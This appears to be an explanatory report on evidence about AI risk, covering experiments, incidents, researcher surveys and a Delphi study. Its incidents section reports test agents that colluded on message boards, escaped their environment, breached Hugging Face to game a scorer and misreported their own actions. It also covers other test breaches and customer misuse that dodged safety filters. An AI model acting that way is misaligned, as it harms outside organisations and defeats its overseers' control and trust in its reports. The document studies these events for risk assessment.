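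Limiting models to advice may not be as safe as it sounds. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials overwhelmed with information may come to rely on a model's recommendations and approve them with little thought. They cite a Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was already testing five language models for military planning in 2023. The objection also applies less to Payne's finding that a model's choices depend heavily on how someone describes the situation than to his other results. If that finding holds, tests in calm conditions are a poor guide to a model's advice in an emergency, such as a warning of a nuclear attack that leaves only minutes to respond.

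### Intent, scale, defence and adaptation

In all four kinds of experiment, the researchers set the goal. Hong's participants tried to produce a virus because they were assigned to, and AISI directed its models to attack. Nobody knows how many people would try such things on their own initiative, and that number could matter more than the uplift. If ten people attempted an attack and each had a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 0.5. An uplift of 1.42 times would raise that to about 0.7. If AI instead gave no real help but made an attack look easy enough that 30 people tried, the expected number would be 1.5.

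The experiments also stop well before mass harm. Producing a small amount of a harmless virus is still far from causing an outbreak, and attacking a single company's network is far from attacking a national grid. Persuasion is the easiest of the four to scale up because the same model can hold a million conversations at once, but it would be difficult to get a million people to listen for 14 minutes.

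The experiments mostly leave out defences, and each omission makes the harm look easier to cause than it would be in practice. Hong's participants took materials from the laboratory's own stock, so no supplier could refuse to sell to them, and no police force was looking for them. Hackenburg's persuaders had no rival arguing the other side in the same conversation. Payne's games had no generals or ministers who might have refused an order.

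Adaptation by attackers or defenders could change the results in either direction. An attacker can take longer than eight weeks, hire someone with experience or wait for a better model, while a defender can fix the weakness that the last attack exploited. Only Hackenburg and colleagues tested anything like this. They let 43 of the debaters spend eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and the debaters did not become significantly more persuasive.

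The models change as well, often faster than researchers can test them on people. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's attack twice as often as the version in the report a month earlier. Hong's trial took eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended. By then, the models its participants had used were no longer the best available.

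## Incidents and misuse recorded so far

Incidents show what people and AI systems have attacked without a researcher telling them to. The largest known case involving AI agents occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

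The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other on an internal OpenAI service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

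The best account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

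According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The damage was much smaller than that access would have allowed. The agents opened only five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to the company's later timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). All five seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models that other companies download. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines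 and replace its credentials.

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already found their flags by a shortcut, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test and attacked Hugging Face only as a means to that end. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

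The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications of the agents' own actions. The agents were testing a way to fool the scorer, and METR saw no case in which an agent said it aimed to fool people.

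METR's account of motive is less reliable than its counts. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but are not confident they would have spotted any.

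Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Whether defenders can match attackers by using the same AI therefore depends partly on whether safety filters allow defensive work.

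OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July. Schneier thinks the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. This matters for the argument about war because a government could easily mistake an attack by agents acting without orders for an act of state, and in this case even the developer took a week to find out that its agents were responsible.

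### Other breaches during tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest in April (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but that outside contractors' test environments were wrongly configured.

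That makes these breaches less alarming than OpenAI's. An agent that attacks a real company because its instructions describe the company as fictional is mistaken about where it is. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the breaches, though. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that signs emerged during the runs that the targets were real, and that the three models involved each reacted differently.

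Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but such a low rate is a poor guide to the danger from many agents running side by side. At OpenAI, one agent set up the main message board and hundreds of others found it, so their decisions to attack were far from independent.

METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and cites a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI regards incidents involving the institute and Irregular, an AI security testing company, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. In September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, which preceded one of its pauses in training.

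### Deliberate misuse

None of these breaches began with a person who wanted to do harm. Much of the public evidence of deliberate misuse comes from AI companies that monitor their own customers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out highly autonomous espionage attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes the same approach among every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

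A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote it until the products no longer could. In a separate intrusion in North Africa, the group stole over 300,000 national identity records. Criminals whom Anthropic associates with the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

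The theft from the supplier supports one step in the argument for a cyber catastrophe, that a single weakness can expose many organisations at once, but the incidents don't show the other steps. These attackers wanted information or money, and stealing data from 200 companies is far less severe than keeping the power off for weeks. The closest case to physical control was a claim by some of the criminals that they could adjust the current in an energy company's home chargers for electric cars.

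Anthropic also describes people using Claude for conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

The biology cases are harder to judge. Anthropic gives five examples of scientists using Claude for work that could support biological weapons, but it does not claim that any of them intended harm. It says it cannot reliably tell a user's intent from such technical conversations.

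In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report (The National, 2026), but this platform was back within days. Its developer had set it up to send questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.

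In the second case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to weak ones, and Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The filters did not stop a customer of another covert platform from using Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposal was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but the people on these projects were professionals working on new compounds.

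Larsen argued that an AI system could do harm through scientists who already ask it which experiments to run. These cases confirm that scientists with access to dangerous viruses do ask, and that some go to considerable trouble to keep asking. But most of the help was planning, analysis and writing. None of the five cases shows an AI system helping anyone overcome the laboratory failures that Xing had in mind.

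Readers also can't tell from the report how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can't see misuse that escapes its monitoring or involves other companies' models. Its search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states gives some sense of proportion. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

### What incident databases count

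Incident databases collect such events, but it is not obvious what one entry should represent. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers Anthropic's three breaches in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official view. The entry is dated 1 September, although the breaches happened between April and July. Counting entries by month therefore gives one incident in September, while counting victims by attack date gives three in the spring and summer.

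Incident counts also omit incidents that nobody has discovered. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed that Claude had broken in. Anthropic had not noticed either until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to check. Without the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic might still have no recorded incidents.

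Companies have reasons to keep quiet about such incidents, and investigators have to take those reasons into account. METR says that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions in editing the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

Publicity, by contrast, inflates the count. After July, journalists looked for stories about escaped agents and companies searched old logs for escapes, so the number of recorded incidents would have risen even if agents had behaved as before. A rising count is therefore weak evidence of rising danger unless the search effort has stayed the same. Severity is a better measure than the count, because a breach as large as July's would be hard to hide for long.

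### From small incidents to large ones

Aviation and nuclear power both learn from near misses. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was unharmed. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates how likely each serious malfunction was to damage the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong.

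The Hugging Face breach had precursors too. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs the company missed and failed to act on.

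So a larger incident did follow small ones within weeks. But this is a single case, and people remember precursors mainly when something worse follows. Nothing comparable to July's attack followed Anthropic's breach in April.

OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot", but there are good reasons to extrapolate from it cautiously. Nobody died in any of these agent incidents. They happened in tests, several of which were badly configured, and for its own testing OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products have. METR thinks OpenAI's usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The agents' aim was also narrow, and an agent trying to raise its test score has no obvious reason to attack a hospital. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seems to have moved on from Hugging Face when it found no connection to its own task.

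These objections weaken the inference but do not refute it. An agent with a more harmful aim, or a person who gave it one, could use the same skills, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Anyone running an open model can leave the filters off. It is also unclear whether anyone's defences ended the attack. Early on 12 July, most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later.

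The breach is good evidence that large groups of agents can attack a company against their developer's wishes, which some people doubted. It also raises the probability of the later steps, but no one can calculate by how much. Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a near miss was to become an accident because they know which barriers were left and how often each one fails. No one has such figures for AI agents, because no one knows how far the agents would have gone if hurting people had helped them with their task. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that an investigation of such an incident should establish whether agents would have done something more severe under other circumstances, but that question was outside the scope OpenAI and METR agreed for this investigation.

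### What zero catastrophes can rule out

If the guess that AI-enhanced drones have caused at least 1,000 extra casualties in Ukraine is even close to right, AI may already have passed the lowest threshold of 50 deaths. No known AI-related event has caused close to a million deaths.

Suppose that a catastrophe of that size has the same chance, p, of happening each year, and that none has happened in the four years since ChatGPT brought AI into wide use. The chance of four clear years is

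(1 − p)^4

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were about 53%, four years without one would be only 5% likely. By the usual statistical standard, four such years therefore rule out only a yearly chance above 53%, which hardly anyone believes in. If the yearly chance were 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 40%, but four years without one would still be 81% likely. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, four such years would be 98% likely. Someone who began by thinking 5% and 0.5% equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by 98 to 81, or about 1.2 to 1. Ruling out 5% a year by the same standard would take 59 years without a catastrophe.

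Even this overstates how informative the record is, because the yearly chance of a catastrophe has probably changed. The models of 2023 could not have carried out the July attack, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about models that can. The record can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction, because people could only ever observe zero extinctions, however high the risk was.

The absence of a catastrophe is better evidence about what ordinary users can do. If only one in a million of the 700 million weekly users wanted to kill on a huge scale and AI had made them able to, there would be 700 such people, and it would be hard to explain why none had done it.

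## Surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists

Researchers can learn little about unprecedented dangers from past incidents, so they also ask people who know the technology what they expect. In the largest surveys, AI researchers rated false information highest on a list of possible harms, and an AI with the wrong goals well below it. This seems to conflict with their median estimate of a 5% or 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

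### Which dangers researchers worry about most

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, the subject of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. It showed 1,345 of them a list of 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the highest shares of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

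- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%);
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%);
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%);
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%);
- AI making economic inequality worse (71%).

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The ranking of concerns had hardly changed. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), false information was still first with 83% and manipulation of opinion second with 77%. Engineered viruses and similar tools, authoritarian control and inequality followed with 69% to 72%. A powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46% of respondents, and an AI that causes a catastrophe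 worried 43%. The answers were 21 months old at publication, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the events of 2026.

Existential risk ranks much lower when researchers have to name their main concern themselves. Portfolio reports that in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named it in answer to an open question. This is evidently the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, which had 53% more respondents than the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

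The most recent poll, and by far the smallest, was run by Cybernews, a trade publication, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Asked to choose the main danger of the next ten years, 39 (37.9%) picked malicious use and 29 (28.2%) picked structural effects, meaning the effects on society as AI spreads. A gap of ten people could easily be chance even in a random sample of this size, and an online poll is unlikely to be random.

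| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading venues | How much concern does each of 11 scenarios deserve over 30 years? | False information 86%, manipulation of opinion 79% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors at the same venues | The same | False information 83%, manipulation of opinion 77% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, published 2025 | More than 4,000 AI researchers | What is your main concern? (open answer) | Existential risk 3% |
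| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | What is the main danger of the next ten years? | Malicious use 37.9%, structural effects 28.2% |

The 43% and the 3% can both be accurate. A researcher who is extremely worried about deepfakes and substantially worried about an AI catastrophe counts toward both totals in the AI Impacts survey. If the same researcher can name only one main concern, they will name deepfakes, and their worry about catastrophe won't be recorded. Open-ended and single-choice questions therefore show people's main concerns, and they can make a widely shared second worry look like a fringe view.

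### Why concern is not probability

A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the two. For example, a researcher might be certain that fake videos will spread and do moderate harm, and think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. She could reasonably answer "substantial concern" to both, even though she thinks the first is 20 times as likely. Saeri and colleagues asked about probability, severity and concern separately in their Delphi study.

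AI Impacts also asked about concern over the next thirty years, but its main extinction question has no time limit. Someone who expects dangerous AI only in the 2070s could consistently give extinction a 10% chance and still put it near the bottom of a list of concerns for the next thirty years.

Researchers can also consider a problem important without considering it urgent. The 2023 survey included a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of those who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

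The Cybernews poll is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that "plausible" is vague. According to Playtech, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. In the same poll, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good and 29.1% expected it to be bad. These answers conflict only if "plausible" means "probable", and one person may call a 2% risk plausible while another reserves the word for a 40% risk.

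AI Impacts asked about automated research in a way that is easier to interpret. In 2023, its median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, defined as technology accelerating at least tenfold in less than five years, is broadly correct. The median probability of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was only 20%. Both medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, so ChatGPT's release does not seem to have changed opinion on this point, though it led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner.

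The ranking of dangers can change again when the question assumes that the worst has happened. Kauk put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models and asked what the most likely primary cause would be if that outcome occurred. Loss of control got 88% of the answers and competition got 10%, while malicious use, the most common choice in the Cybernews poll, got almost none. Deliberate misuse may well be more likely than loss of control to cause serious harm, but less likely to cause harm from which nobody recovers.

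However, the comparison is between models' answers to one question and people's answers to another, so it can't show how much the wording matters. The models' answers also aren't additional evidence about the danger. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models largely repeat what people have written.

### The wording of the extinction question

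In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question at random. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
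| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, has an extremely bad effect (e.g. human extinction) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. If the two groups held the same views, a gap at least this large between the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In 2022, the medians were also 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall. Perhaps people find extinction easier to imagine when the question gives a cause.

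In the fourth question, respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for the worst outcome was little more than half the mean for the first question, probably because people give fewer very high answers when they must also assign probabilities to good outcomes. The median was 5% for both questions, so it depends less on the question format than the mean does.

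Even the trend in researchers' concern can depend on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad effect fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Reports of a 10% median in the fourth survey are correct. Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, also gives a median of 10%, with a mean of 18%.

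The median had doubled in a year, but concern rose only modestly. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Suppose that 55 out of 100 researchers say 5% or less and the other 45 say 10% or more, which makes the median 5%. If six people change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.3 percentage points. In the actual surveys, the mean across all three versions of the question rose from about 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% in the fourth survey.

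The 10% figure isn't a consensus either. In the fourth survey, a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, according to figures Hanania quotes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves a non-expert with little to go on. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, because people should want to reduce either risk at least a hundredfold. That is a fair answer to anyone deciding between those two numbers, but it won't persuade the researchers who put the risk at or near zero.

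Examples in a question could affect the answers even more than its wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who did not. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but AI Impacts has not shown them such examples.

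Some evidence suggests that AI researchers have underestimated the pace of progress in their field. In 2023, they expected AI to take about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Three years later, people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, the Los Angeles Times reports. The comparison is imperfect because most open questions are easier than a Millennium Prize problem. It also doesn't show whether researchers underestimate the danger, which depends on how people and AI systems behave as well as on what AI can do.

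Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI vary greatly with how the question is worded. In the fourth survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The authors don't know why they are 56 years apart.

Survey results on policy are also hard to compare. The fourth AI Impacts survey asked what global pace of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, apparently the Cybernews poll, favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion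 may have shifted after the Hugging Face breach, but the sample and the question also differed, so the difference between the results doesn't measure the shift. Researchers agree far more about safety research, which 72% of those in the fourth AI Impacts survey wanted more of.

### Who answers and who doesn't

Most people who receive these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and O'Donovan and colleagues had 4%. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate concern, and a larger sample won't correct this.

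A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected to the 2023 results, arguing that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this made much difference. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. If the extinction questions had put off sceptics, more people should have dropped out on reaching them.

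AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is the most convincing evidence that activists did not produce the 5% median. It is also a reason not to treat 5% as the product of careful analysis.

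Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts thinks they could be about 10% of those who didn't reply, though it considers this unlikely. That would be 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. For the 2024 median to fall from 10% to 1%, about a third of everyone invited would have to be sceptics who stayed away.

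Known differences in response rates between groups are a smaller problem. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and his co-authors report that most groups responded at similar rates. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's estimate of that risk.

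AI Impacts is harsher about the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. It objects that the team did not explain clearly how it chose whom to invite, apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and does not seem to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. These complaints are reasonable, though they come from the team behind the competing survey. They make the 3% figure less precise, but the bias would have to be enormous for existential risk to be most researchers' main concern.

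The AI Impacts sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names, as Portfolio notes. These staff see the most capable systems first, but they also have a financial interest in them, so it isn't clear in which direction their absence changes the results.

### People who specialise in the risks

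Grace and colleagues found that people who have thought more about AI risk tend to give higher probabilities. Severin Field's 2025 survey on why experts disagree likewise links concern to familiarity with the concepts of AI safety. The arguments could persuade people who study them, or worried people could be more likely to study them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because each person answers only once. A better test would be to recruit researchers who don't know the arguments, explain them to a random half, and then ask both halves for a probability.

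Many AI researchers think that people worry about future AI risks largely because they misunderstand AI research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how far such misunderstanding explains people's concerns, and about 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Safety specialists can respond that their critics don't know the arguments about AI risk.

The gap between experts and the public fits the second view somewhat better. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. But the experts could be more hopeful because they understand AI better, because they chose to work on it, or because they expect to gain from it. A person can also expect a good effect overall and still see a 5% or 10% chance of disaster.

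Estimates from individual specialists are often much higher. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and calls that number absurdly high.

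Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews can show that some people close to the technology are very worried, and why, but not how common that worry is among their colleagues.

The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The newspaper's summary changes this to "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Hubinger's estimate is a far stronger claim than the 10% median in the fourth AI Impacts survey, because it covers only extinction and only the next ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over ten years would become a 65% chance over a century.

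## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The most detailed ranking of AI dangers comes from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. Experts estimated how severe each of 24 risks could become by 2030, and separately named the risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and concentration of power rank near the top on both measures. How the other risks rank depends heavily on the measure, and there are good reasons to doubt the study's high probabilities of catastrophe.

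### How the experts gave their ratings

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who named their type of employer, about 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

The panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when naming their top concerns, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

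MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology behind the study, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the next five years.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
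| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale covered eight other kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

They did all this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

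### Why equal averages can mean different dangers

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by expected severity. They number the levels from 1 to 5, multiply each number by its probability and add up the results, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. Here are two invented risks:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
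| Risk A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 28% | 22% | 3.47 |
| Risk B | 2% | 10% | 37% | 41% | 10% | 3.47 |

Risk A's expected severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.28 × 4 + 0.22 × 5 = 3.47. Risk B has the same expected severity but less than half the chance of a catastrophe.

This happens because the calculation treats every step on the scale as equally large. Going from minor to substantial harm might add a few deaths, while going from severe to catastrophic might add a million. Even with every loss at the minimum for its level, risk A would cost about $22 billion on average and risk B about $10 billion.

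Some of the experts disagreed about how likely extreme outcomes were. One who rated misalignment expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller failures by 2030. That expert put fewer points at the two ends of the scale than someone who expected a single superintelligence would have, since a superintelligence might either behave well or cause a disaster. Two such people could agree on the expected severity but give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

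### How the order changes

The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts who named it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
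| Competition | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |

The expected severity scores of these five risks are all within 0.05 points of each other. Their chances of catastrophe differ more, though the intervals overlap. False information is fifth by expected severity but at best seventh by chance of catastrophe, because misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) also rank above it. Its raters apparently expected a lot of serious harm short of catastrophe.

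Competition's rank changes the most when mitigations are taken into account. Its estimated chance of causing catastrophe falls from 16.6% to 7%, while that of dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12%. One expert thought developers could reduce competition among themselves fairly easily, for example by jointly owning an insurance company that set minimum safety standards and policed its members, but was less sure about competition between states.

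However, this scenario assumes that companies and governments make a reasonable effort, which competition discourages. The 7% is an estimate of the danger if they make that effort, and it doesn't include the chance that they won't.

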